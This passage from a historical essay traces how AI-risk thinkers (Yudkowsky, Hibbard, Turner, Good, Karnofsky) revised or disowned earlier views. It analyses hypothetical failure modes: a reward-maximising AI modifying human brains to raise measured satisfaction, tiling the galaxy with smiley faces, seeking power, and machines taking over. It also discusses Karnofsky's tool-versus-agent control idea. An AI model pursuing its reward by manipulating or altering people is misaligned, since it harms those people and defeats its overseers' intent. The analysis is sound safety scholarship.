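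The second is the open-source project. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action*, Yudkowsky says that throwing out the assumption that AI was safe should have had a large effect on his strategy, and that he "did at least" give up his idea of an open-source project. This implies that he gave it up for the sake of safety. But in the earlier notice on the Plan, he had explained the change by saying that seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought.

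The date of the collapse is also uncertain. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* puts it in late 2002, and the LessWrong Wiki puts it in 2003. Yudkowsky wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that people who were there had already corrected his recollections once, and that he was not sure of the order of events, "let alone what year". A commenter on that essay thought that most of the events had happened about a year earlier, and recalled feeling relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out "in late 2000 or early 2001". Yudkowsky launched the book in June 2001, so the commenter's dates are unreliable too. The commenter was probably thinking of Yudkowsky's decision to take Friendly AI seriously, which the essays treat as a separate event.

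Other people have merged the two events as well. The reader who came up with the gnome wrote that Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" when he realised how close he had come to causing an extinction. By his own account, he had already been working on Friendly AI for about two years by then, and he most regretted that delay. MIRI's history of itself describes a single change of direction between 2000 and 2003, a range that fits every version.

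A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted a message Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002, the month in question, but could not tell whether it came before or after his realisation. In it, Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organisations working on enhancing human intelligence, and that he would gladly contribute his ideas if someone provided at least a hundred million dollars a year. Nobody was paying enough attention for that, he wrote, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". The quoted passage has the urgency of the earlier texts, and nothing in it suggests that he had just decided to stop. He may have changed his mind in private well before he changed how he wrote.

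If Yudkowsky was unsure whether his thinking broke with the past in 2002 or 2003, that may explain why the website calls the texts from those years "an iffy call". A cut-off at the end of 2002 also fits the date he gives in the essays, while the cut-off at the end of 2001 matches no event in them.

He also left out his failed forecasts, including the target dates for superhuman AI. That omission became a grievance in the 2022 dispute over *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. The essays have also changed since 2008. In the version of *That Tiny Note of Discord* on a site that collects them, Yudkowsky's self of 2000 thinks of Atkins as "paying for MIRI right now", although the Institute did not adopt that name until 2013.

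## Bill Hibbard's admission of error in his 2001 proposal for safe AI

Like Yudkowsky, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who wrote a magazine column on data visualisation, took back a plan for safe AI. He published the plan in 2001 and posted a short note in September 2012 admitting an error in it. The note was much more precise than the notices on Yudkowsky's website, since it listed three publications, one error and one replacement. Readers can still easily misunderstand it, because Yudkowsky had criticised the plan for years and Hibbard admitted to a different error from the one Yudkowsky was best known for alleging.

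### Machines that love people

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected people to build intelligent machines within about a century. He doubted that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could control them, because he thought rules are always ambiguous and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He thought a learning machine needs values the way people need emotions, and he wanted its basic emotion to be love for all humans.

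Hibbard proposed that programmers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire the result" into more powerful machines as their innate values. These machines would use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward, with human happiness as the reward. They would also learn to predict happiness, so that they could take the future into account.

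Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine built to maximise average happiness might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people, so he suggested a mother's love as the model, because a mother values each child and helps where help is needed. He also ruled out giving the machines any interests of their own. But he did not discuss whether they might make people happy by changing what people are like, and later in the column he even welcomed such a change. People who moved their minds into machines would lose their selfish emotions through "constant and irresistible negative reinforcement", and the result might be a paradise of unselfish humans. He imagined they would agree to this in exchange for long life and greater intelligence, which makes it different from what he later feared.

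### The smiley-face objection

In the draft chapter he sent out in June 2006, Yudkowsky quoted the passage about hard-wiring. He asked whether a system trained on smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence with that system built in might leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

Hibbard objected by email that a superintelligence would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. In a later web page, *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he called the scenario contradictory because the AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn the difference, and accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason".

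Yudkowsky had already answered Hibbard's emails on 12 June. He wrote that the AI could of course tell the two apart, but he doubted that it would sort them the way Hibbard wanted. In the 2008 post *Magical Categories*, he illustrated this with a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. It passed a test on photographs they had held back, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never found a source for the story and that it might not be true.

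The argument doesn't depend on the story. Suppose the training pictures show smiles, frowns, cats and boats. None of them shows a molecular smiley face, so a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits the pictures as well as a rule that excludes them. An AI that learned the wrong rule would behave well until it could make molecular smiley faces, and by then its programmers might not be able to correct it.

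On 15 June, Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously about what is human, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to agree with them if rewarded for doing so. A commenter on *Magical Categories*, apparently the AI researcher Shane Legg, later said similarly that a superintelligence might turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but would not do so by accident.

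Hibbard's reply is a fair criticism of the example, but it does not defend the 2001 design. In that design, "relatively simple machines" learn to recognise happiness, and what they learn stays fixed. The superintelligence would go on pursuing whatever those machines had learned, however well it understood people. The reply works better for his 2004 version, in which the AI keeps learning to recognise happiness and people's agreement is its reward.

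### What each man took back in 2006

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticise the 2004 version instead. He wrote that he did "repudiate" his earlier statement that the recognition of humans and their emotions should be hard-wired, because he thought people might take new physical forms that a fixed system would not recognise as human. On 15 June he added that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper, though he saw no chance of that. He had therefore disowned part of the proposal six years before the note, for a different reason from the one he gave there.

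Yudkowsky kept the quotation because he saw no relevant difference between the two versions and thought the 2001 passage was clearer to outsiders. In a message of 6 June, he said he had singled it out because it came from a "peer-reviewed AI journal". That description is doubtful, since Hibbard called the piece a column and published it in *Computer Graphics*. Yudkowsky did offer a footnote with a link to Hibbard's reply, and asked Hibbard to say exactly which old ideas he was repudiating.

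Yudkowsky accepted the same treatment of his own work. He wrote that he would not enjoy seeing someone quote *Creating Friendly AI* as an example of what not to do, but that it would be a legitimate example as long as they made clear that he had moved on. Hibbard was sure that Yudkowsky had not disowned everything in the book. On 12 June, Yudkowsky replied that he could not "think offhand of any particular positive proposal" in it that he would call correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

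Hibbard wrote this eight days after asking people to redirect their links to the book, and it is a much stronger disavowal than that request. He made it only because an opponent had raised the subject during a long argument about something else, and few readers of the book are likely to find it there.

### The note of September 2012

Hibbard begins *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) by saying that in the column he "primarily intended to address the political problem of safe AI" and described a technical solution only informally. The column only partly supports this. It includes a paragraph on regulation and a few remarks on the social contract, but much more of it is about religion, consciousness and moving human minds into machines.

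Politics was Hibbard's main concern by May 2003. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) put the Singularity Institute's neglect of politics first among its faults. He expected companies to build machines that valued profit, and governments to build machines that valued power, unless a public movement stopped them. These later arguments may have influenced how he remembered the column in 2012. But the column summarised a draft book, which may have been more political.

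Hibbard then says that he repeated and cleaned up the idea in a 2004 symposium paper and in a 2008 article, *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*. He quotes the 2008 version, in which any mind much more intelligent than a normal human must "value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds". The 2001 column describes machines that learn to read happiness from expressions, voices and gestures, and does not mention life satisfaction. By using the later wording, Hibbard makes the smiley-face objection look weaker than it was, because a drawing can pass for a happy expression much more easily than for a satisfying life.

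Hibbard then admits that the AI would "maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" so that it could satisfy them more easily. He calls this one example of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and refers readers to page 239 of Marcus Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) and to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. He declares the idea in all three of his publications "superseded" by his 2012 paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*.

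Hibbard only mentions the smiley faces at the end, where he cites "a claim" that his 2001 idea would fill the galaxy with them, without naming Yudkowsky. He links to his explanation of why the claim is wrong, and writes that the argument is "moot" because he has now admitted "the true error".

Hibbard probably recognised the error not long before he wrote the note. In November 2011, *Model-based Utility Functions* still cited his 2008 proposal as a forerunner of his new approach. He may have cited it only for the idea that a machine should keep learning to recognise people, but he would have had good reason to add a warning if he already thought the proposal dangerous.

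### Why a perfect measure would not help

A reward-maximising AI chooses the action with the highest expected reward. For an action a, this is

E(a) = Σ P(o | a) × R(o)

where o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is its probability if the AI takes the action, and R(o) is the reward it brings. In Hibbard's design, the reward is people's measured satisfaction.

Suppose that the AI can either serve people as they are or modify their brains. People want incompatible things and get bored, so serving them yields a satisfaction of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Modified people are satisfied with anything, and score 1.0. If both results are certain, then

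E(serve) = 1 × 0.7 = 0.7

E(modify) = 1 × 1.0 = 1.0

and the AI modifies them. If the procedure sometimes failed and left people with no satisfaction at all, the AI would still choose it whenever the chance of success was above 70%.

The formula is flawed because it counts the satisfaction of whoever exists after the AI acts and gives no weight to whether they wanted to be modified. The AI correctly measures the modified people as satisfied, so a better way of recognising satisfaction would not change the result.

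Hibbard's 2004 revision does not help, and could make the problem worse. The AI learns what happiness is from the agreement of people it recognises as human, so once it has modified those people, they decide whether they count as happy. In 2006 he also suggested several refinements, such as treating the dead as maximally unhappy, so that the AI would not kill unhappy people, and giving unhappiness more weight than happiness. These would discourage killing, but the extra weight on unhappiness would give the AI an even stronger reason to modify the unhappiest people first.

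His 2011 approach addressed a related fault, in which an AI deceives itself by tampering with its own observations. He proposed basing the AI's values on a model of the world that it infers from those observations. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compared this to the way people watch films without confusing them with real life. But an AI that modifies people to be satisfied is not deceiving itself, because its model accurately shows satisfied people. To keep it from modifying them, the AI would have to judge the result by the values people had beforehand. If people today would rate being modified at 0.1 and being served at 0.7, the AI would choose to serve them.

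### One error or two

Yudkowsky used Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of a dangerous idea, and Hibbard resisted. In a 2012 note with "error" in its title, Hibbard agreed that the design was unsafe, but he explicitly rejected Yudkowsky's smiley-face argument and denied that Yudkowsky had identified the reason. A historian might easily mistake the note for a concession to Yudkowsky.

Whether Hibbard was right to separate the two errors depends on which of Yudkowsky's arguments he meant. Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposed that Hibbard had taught an AI exactly which human expressions are smiles. He wrote that once the AI became a superintelligence, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies. This AI classifies smiles correctly and modifies people to get more of them, much as Hibbard's admission describes.

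| What the AI produces | Source | Would accurate recognition of humans and their happiness prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular smiley faces | Yudkowsky, 2006 | Yes, because they are not human |
| Human faces fixed in a smile | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Yes, because the people are not happy |
| People changed so that they are easy to satisfy | Hibbard, 2012 | No |

The first and last errors are distinct, since better recognition removes only the first. An AI that was unable to touch people could not modify them, but it could still make smiley faces. The middle case partly resembles both, because the AI relies on a poor sign of happiness and also interferes with people to produce it.

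Yudkowsky had also described something very close to the last case long before Hibbard admitted it, in the *Creating Friendly AI* dialogue about an AI that offers to rewire its programmer's brain. Hibbard had read at least parts of that book by May 2003, when he criticised it section by section, though he may have missed or forgotten the dialogue. In 2008, a commenter on *Magical Categories* suggested that Yudkowsky replace the smiley faces with an AI that drugs the water supply to make everyone content. Yudkowsky had seen the real problem but chose to make his case with a more vivid example that Hibbard found easier to dismiss, so the note should not be used as evidence that Yudkowsky had overlooked it.

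Hibbard is right that the smiley-face argument no longer matters as a criticism of a plan he has withdrawn. It still applies to other designs in which an AI learns human values from examples, because someone has to make sure it learns the intended rule.

### Alex Turner's paper on power-seeking

The AI researcher Alex Turner has more recently made a similar admission. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that in many environments most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can go left and be shut down, or go right and choose between two other final states. If only the final state matters and each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward, going right is best two times out of three. The theorems apply only to optimal policies, which are rules of behaviour that earn as much reward as possible. Turner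 and colleagues acknowledged this limit, but wrote that they expected "the key conclusions to generalize".

Turner later decided that this way of thinking about trained AI was wrong. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" during training, and that the agent does not normally come to value reward for its own sake. On this view, the behaviour that would maximise a reward function is a poor guide to what a system trained with it will do. He has since written that the 2021 paper makes this mistake "super strongly" and that its focus on optimal policies is "misleading as an alignment frame". In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he regretted having "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems".

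Unlike Hibbard, he has not withdrawn the main result. The theorems remain true, and he has said he is proud of the paper and thinks it was "well-written within its scope". He disowns the use of those theorems to predict how trained AI systems will behave.

The conference's web page for the published paper has no notice or correction, and its abstract still refers to "the objectives we specify for them". Turner says he has added disclaimers to an updated version, which he calls "at least passable", so whether readers see a warning depends on which copy they open. Similarly, the copy of Hibbard's 2001 column on his university website does not mention the note in which he admitted the error.

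## I. J. Good and Holden Karnofsky: authors who came to think AI more dangerous

Hibbard and Turner each found a fault in their own technical work, whereas I. J. Good and Holden Karnofsky came to think AI was more dangerous than they had first believed. Good, a statistician whose 1965 paper led to the idea of a seed AI, proposed changing one word of that paper in a biography he never published. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long account of why he changed his mind.

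### The last invention, on one condition

Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He gave no argument for this there and went straight on to possible ways to design one. He thought it more likely than not that people would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

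Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine would set off what he called an "intelligence explosion", and he concluded that people would never need to invent anything again.

That conclusion held only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good apparently expected people to learn the method from the machine rather than work it out themselves, so they would have to take its advice when they had no other way of controlling it. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes the passage but stops just before this condition, although MIRI spent years on the problem the condition raises.

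Good also put a price on the machine. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes to build it. On those figures, the project is worth funding if its chance of success is above

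0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. But he also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might make the human race "redundant". If the sign is negative, a better chance of success makes the project worse.

Good had already described the worst outcome more bluntly. In a December 1958 lecture at IBM, which the company printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he said that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes these lines in a history of ideas about AI risk. In a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which The Decoder has republished, the novelist Vernor Vinge remarked that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences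 of his argument. That is fair to the 1965 paper, but Good had named the most disturbing consequence, human extermination, in the paper printed six years earlier.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award, and he submitted a biography written in the third person. The documentary maker James Barrat quoted from it in his book *Our Final Invention* (2013), and the passage also appears in an online excerpt, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* (Barrat). After repeating his old opening sentence, Good said that he had written it during the Cold War and that he "now suspects" that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and added that "we are lemmings".

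Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Barrat thought probably only Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and close friend for about thirty years, knew it existed. After Good's death, she told Barrat from memory that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and then gave him a copy of the biography. The public evidence is therefore Barrat's transcription of Pendleton's copy.

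That is enough to establish that Good had become pessimistic about controlling such machines. Pendleton remembered the change before she found the document, and neither she nor Barrat had an obvious reason to invent it. The passage also quotes the 1965 paper accurately twice, though Barrat could have checked those quotations against the paper. A scan of the biography would be better for anything that depends on exact wording, because Barrat marks an omission in the middle of the passage and is not always careful with facts. He says Good was born in 1915, died at ninety-two and was eulogized at his funeral in 2009, which is hard to reconcile.

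The edited sentence makes little sense taken literally, because "The extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine" would mean that people are safe as long as nobody builds one soon. Good was probably turning his old line into a grim joke, so the reason he gave shows his view better than the word he changed.

Good did not withdraw his argument for an intelligence explosion. His later fear depended on it, because machines that could not outthink people would have trouble taking over. He had said in 1965 that people would be safe if the machine was docile, but he lost confidence that it would be. By 1998 he thought competition between countries would prevent people from keeping control, presumably because any country that paused to make its machine docile would lose the race. He did not mention such competition when he stated the condition in 1965, so the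 biography adds a premise as well as changing the conclusion.

The reversal need not reflect a large change in belief. Suppose that a good outcome is worth one megakeynes and a bad one costs the same. Someone who thinks a good outcome 60% likely values the machine at

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2

megakeynes. If that person's confidence falls to 40%, the value becomes −0.2, and "survival" has to become "extinction". Good's confidence may have fallen much further than that, but the single word cannot settle how far. He had spent his career studying degrees of belief, so his choice of "suspects" deserves some weight.

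Others have dropped that hedge. Barrat wrote that he and Good "both believed the intelligence explosion wouldn't end well". On a software mailing list, Barton W. (2023) wrote that Good had reportedly said an ultraintelligent machine "would lead to the extinction of humans". The original sentence kept circulating without a correction. In March 2005 the statistics department at Virginia Tech, where Good had been a professor, reissued the opening of the paper with "survival" unchanged. In 2016, three years after Barrat's book came out, the chip company Graphcore quoted the same line in a post for the centenary of Good's birth, as evidence that he "fundamentally believed" such machines would benefit humanity.

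### Why Karnofsky would not fund the Institute

Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute to donors. He presented the detailed arguments as his own, not GiveWell's.

In his first argument, Karnofsky assumed that the Institute had designed an AI to pursue a Friendly goal, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people had checked the proof that it was safe. He still put the chance of a catastrophe at over 90% if the Institute then switched the AI on. The proof might contain an error or define safety wrongly, or the AI might have a false picture of the world. He compared switching it on to "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", with no experiment beforehand.

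Karnofsky thought developers had a safer option, and that the Institute had ignored it. His example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one. It does not drive the car, and it has no reason to trick anyone into taking its route. He called such a program a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. He believed programmers could almost always separate the calculation from the action, and that a very intelligent tool could even help them learn how to build a safe agent.

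People had objected that developers would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals did, which is close to the reason Good gave in 1998. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, so the right response was to stop such people rather than develop the theory.

Third, he argued that the Institute's scenario depended on too many assumptions. Specialised programs might transform the world before any sudden jump to general intelligence, or programmers might build helpfulness into AI as a normal part of making it work. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

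Karnofsky also doubted that the Institute was competent. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and he saw no good evidence for its apparent belief that its people were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Some supporters told him the stakes justified donating even if the chance of success was tiny, which is how Good had justified building the machine. Karnofsky rejected that reasoning, and noted that the Institute's most prominent people did too.

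Karnofsky still thought AI could be dangerous. In a June 2010 blog post (GiveWell 2010), he had written of "enormous risks and upsides" and regretted that many people laughed at the subject. In May 2011 he worked out the tool idea in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute. In the transcript, which GiveWell published (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), he agreed that a powerful tool would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. In his 2012 essay he called reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause, but he thought the Institute was more likely to increase that risk than reduce it, if its work had any effect.

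### What he took back in 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy and had come to regard AI risk as an outstanding cause for donors. On 6 September he posted a summary, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). The full account is in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

| Objection in 2012 | Position in 2016 |
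|---|---|
| A carefully designed Friendly agent would still probably cause a catastrophe | Not discussed |
| Developers could build tools instead of agents | Weakened, because building useful tools might prove too difficult |
| The Institute's scenario was too specific | Not discussed directly, though he now saw more value in preparing for risks early |
| The Institute had few impressive endorsements | Withdrawn as strong evidence against its arguments |
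| The Institute was a weak organisation | Partly out of date, because MIRI had improved |
| A tiny chance of success is not a good enough reason to donate | Not withdrawn, though he thought key MIRI staff seldom relied on this argument |

Karnofsky said the most important change in his thinking was about why the Singularity Institute lacked expert endorsements. In 2012 he had assumed that an important subject would have recognised experts, and that if they didn't support the Institute, they probably had strong arguments against it that they hadn't bothered to state. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question of AI risk or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have an answer to it.

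Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave Karnofsky a better test of how AI researchers would respond to MIRI's message, which he thought was very similar to the book's. He would have predicted that they would ignore or attack the book, but it attracted a great deal of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. Reports from a conference in early 2015 persuaded him that researchers had no hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, so he could have learned very little from experts' silence.

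Karnofsky gave two reasons for trusting the tool idea less. The technical reason was that, in reinforcement learning, it may be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool, and it is hard to see how a trained system reaches its answers. The other was that he had seen no AI researcher use the distinction between tools and agents in response to Bostrom. His earlier guess that experts privately held some such argument had therefore failed, though this does not identify a flaw in the idea itself.

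Karnofsky also distinguished being wrong from being "mistaken", by which he meant that he should have changed his mind sooner and easily could have. He said that several of his old views were wrong, but he did not feel he had been mistaken, because he had understood the basic arguments he was rejecting and it took new evidence to change his mind. Most of that evidence did date from after 2012, which makes his claim plausible, but he has an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion.

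A reader of the 2012 essay could easily miss all this. The copy on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, has only one update by Karnofsky at the top, which dates from September 2012 and points to replies from the Institute. The 2016 summary appears further down, but only in a long, automatically generated list of pages that link to the essay, where nothing marks it as the author's own revision. The 2016 account, however, links to the essay repeatedly.

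### What each revision shows about the earlier belief

Good's remark is good evidence that he was worried in 1998, partly because he had little to gain from it. He never published it, but he wrote it for the people giving him an award, so it was not private. Karnofsky wrote for the public, to whom he was explaining why his organisation now made grants that he would once have opposed. That gave him a motive to present the change as reasonable, but it also led him to give reasons that others could check.

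The remark adds very little evidence of what Good believed in 1965. The 1958 lecture and the paper itself both show that he did not think these machines safe, though a reader who had only the biography might suppose he once did. The remark also does not explain why he thought human survival required such a machine. He mentioned the Cold War only to date the sentence. Barrat's suggestion that he had the arms race and other looming dangers in mind is reasonable, but it is an inference.

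Karnofsky named a 2011 document as the best record of what he had thought since 2007, and linked to older posts, including the one from June 2010. He recalled in 2016 that he had always thought the subject deserved more serious attention, and the 2010 post supports this. He also recalled that the disagreement about tools had not seemed important to him until about mid-2011, which fits the emails with Tallinn.

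Karnofsky's memory of the missing endorsements is harder to confirm. In 2016 he said that in 2012 he had taken them as a sign that computer scientists had strong arguments against the Institute. The 2012 essay instead treats the lack of endorsements as evidence that the Institute argued badly, and the possible endorsers it discusses are the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky may well have had the computer scientists in mind and left them out because he had no counterargument of theirs to quote. But the essay offers no direct evidence that he held this belief, whose failure he considered the most important, so readers have to rely on his recollection four years later.

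## The 2022 dispute over whether disowned predictions still count

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel thought Karnofsky's explanation of why he had changed his mind was a reason to trust Karnofsky's future judgment. In June 2022, Garfinkel said that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had published nothing comparable about his own failed forecasts.

In April 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay, widely known as "Death with Dignity", in which he treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view on trust. He argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who had long thought about the subject. He put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, but still considered it extremely serious.

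Garfinkel gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence. The two he called "fairly clearcut" both come from texts that Yudkowsky had disowned. Most of the rest concern views that Yudkowsky still held, such as his expectation in 2008 that a small team with modest computers might suddenly transform the world. In 2022, nobody could yet say for certain whether those views were wrong.

### Two forecasts with dates

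Garfinkel's first example comes from an essay, apparently *Staring into the Singularity*, that Yudkowsky wrote at seventeen and revised until he was about twenty. Yudkowsky reported that Eric Drexler now expected nanotechnology in about 2013, and added, "My own guess would be no later than 2010". He wanted superhuman AI to arrive before nanotechnology because of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse".

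Garfinkel summarised Yudkowsky's prediction as human extinction by default, but it combines a date with a claim about danger. The date was wrong, and the claim about danger remains untested because nobody has built the nanotechnology. A MIRI employee commented that Yudkowsky might have meant only the much weaker claim that some misuse was virtually certain. The employee agreed that the wrong date counted against Yudkowsky, and noted that Drexler, the main authority on nanotechnology, had been about as overconfident.

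The wording varies between copies. The version the employee quoted gives Drexler's date as 2015. Another commenter could not find Yudkowsky's own guess in the copy Garfinkel had linked to. Both versions that include the guess give 2010, so he almost certainly made the forecast, but its exact date is uncertain.

The other clear example is from 2001, when the Singularity Institute expected its AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel left out the next sentence, in which the institute called this "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the hedge made the forecast fairly modest, closer to a 70% range than a 90% one.

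Yudkowsky was less guarded in a mailing-list message of 17 January 2001. A subscriber had recalled that the expected date of the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". His main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing" himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power required by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and thought nanotechnology was advancing faster than expected.

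Another of his reasons for 2008 was that he had stopped asking how late the Singularity might come and started asking when he would need to do something to get it done beforehand. The year was therefore partly a planning date, like the 2010 target in Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, and less of a forecast. That reason does not explain his remark about 2025, which suggests that he was more confident than the Institute's page implied.

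### School essays or a life's work

Habryka replied that using the nanotechnology forecast was about as sensible as criticising someone's "old high-school essays". At school he had believed that each nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year, and that the American economy would collapse because the government was building a surveillance state. He wasn't ashamed of this, and thought critics could hold such opinions against Yudkowsky only because Yudkowsky had been honest enough to write them down. He also quoted the disavowal on Yudkowsky's homepage.

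Another commenter objected that twenty-year-olds are usually at university, not at school. Habryka conceded the point and explained that he had confused the American system with the German one, in which he was still at school at nineteen.

Garfinkel had mentioned Yudkowsky's age twice in the post, but he rejected the comparison with a teenager who fears nuclear power. He thought such a teenager has usually picked up the idea from other people, while Yudkowsky had reached an unusual conclusion after long reflection, then helped to found an organisation and devoted his working life to it. The old belief also resembled Yudkowsky's current one, since in both cases he expected a new technology to kill everyone soon.

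The MIRI employee thought this counted in Yudkowsky's favour, because holding an alarming belief and doing nothing about it is worse than acting on it. Habryka added that he had acted on his own fears by helping to found a workshop for programmers with a strong interest in privacy, and that perhaps people should judge him by that too.

Yudkowsky's actions reveal something about his judgment, whether or not he deserves praise for them. People say many things at twenty that they would not act on, but he staked his career on this prediction. That makes it better evidence of his judgment than an ordinary school essay, although it dates from more than twenty years before the dispute.

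### What Yudkowsky had disowned

Habryka also argued that Yudkowsky had already acknowledged these mistakes by disowning his early views dozens of times. Garfinkel, who knew about the blanket disavowal and the 2008 essays, replied that they explained why Yudkowsky had taken so long to worry about AI safety but did not discuss why his forecasts had failed. The essays support Garfinkel on this. The MIRI employee asked which mental error Yudkowsky had still not written about, and the obvious answer is whatever error led him to predict such early dates.

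Garfinkel's complaint was weaker for the newer examples. Habryka pointed out that Yudkowsky still believed those arguments, so apologising for them would have been dishonest. A critic could still say the arguments were wrong, but not that Yudkowsky had failed to admit changing his mind about them.

Another commenter thought the disavowal was irrelevant because Garfinkel was assessing a record, and "this disavowal doesn't erase a bad prediction from your track record". Habryka answered that it mattered whether the forecaster had learned anything, and that people should trust Yudkowsky less if he had called the failure bad luck and said he would reason the same way again. A third commenter agreed that the age of the forecasts was a good reason to discount them, but thought the disavowal was not, because anyone can disown a prediction once it has failed.

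Garfinkel then said he would have been satisfied by a post in which Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent years fearing extinction from nanotechnology, had been wrong, and had changed how he forecast the risk from AI as a result. Garfinkel had looked for such a post and not found one, though he allowed that he might have missed it. Habryka offered him a passage from a dialogue published six months earlier.

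### The "teenaged futurist" of 1999

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued against predicting when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. The essay is a dialogue between him and several other characters, some based on real people. One is Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Institute, who has read a draft and thinks it should mention a "teenaged futurist" who made predictions of his own. The futurist is Yudkowsky, who in 1999 called 2020 the most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass humanity and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015.

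Yudkowsky agrees that people might find this relevant, but he is reluctant to use it himself because he dislikes people who fail at something and then argue that nobody else could do better. A character called Humbali, who represents a modesty Yudkowsky considers foolish, complains that the young Yudkowsky did not even give a range of probabilities. Yudkowsky replies that hardly anyone did so in 1999. He had not yet read *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a book about common errors of reasoning, which a reader, Emil Gilliam, sent him in 2002.

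Yudkowsky also jokes that the forerunners of effective altruism could not have known about such ranges because "I haven't told them to do that yet!" One of Garfinkel's commenters took the history seriously and disputed it, pointing out that Robin Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996. Habryka accepted that this reduced the credit due to Yudkowsky. Hanson's earlier work also weakens the excuse, because a careful forecaster in 1999 could have found better methods.

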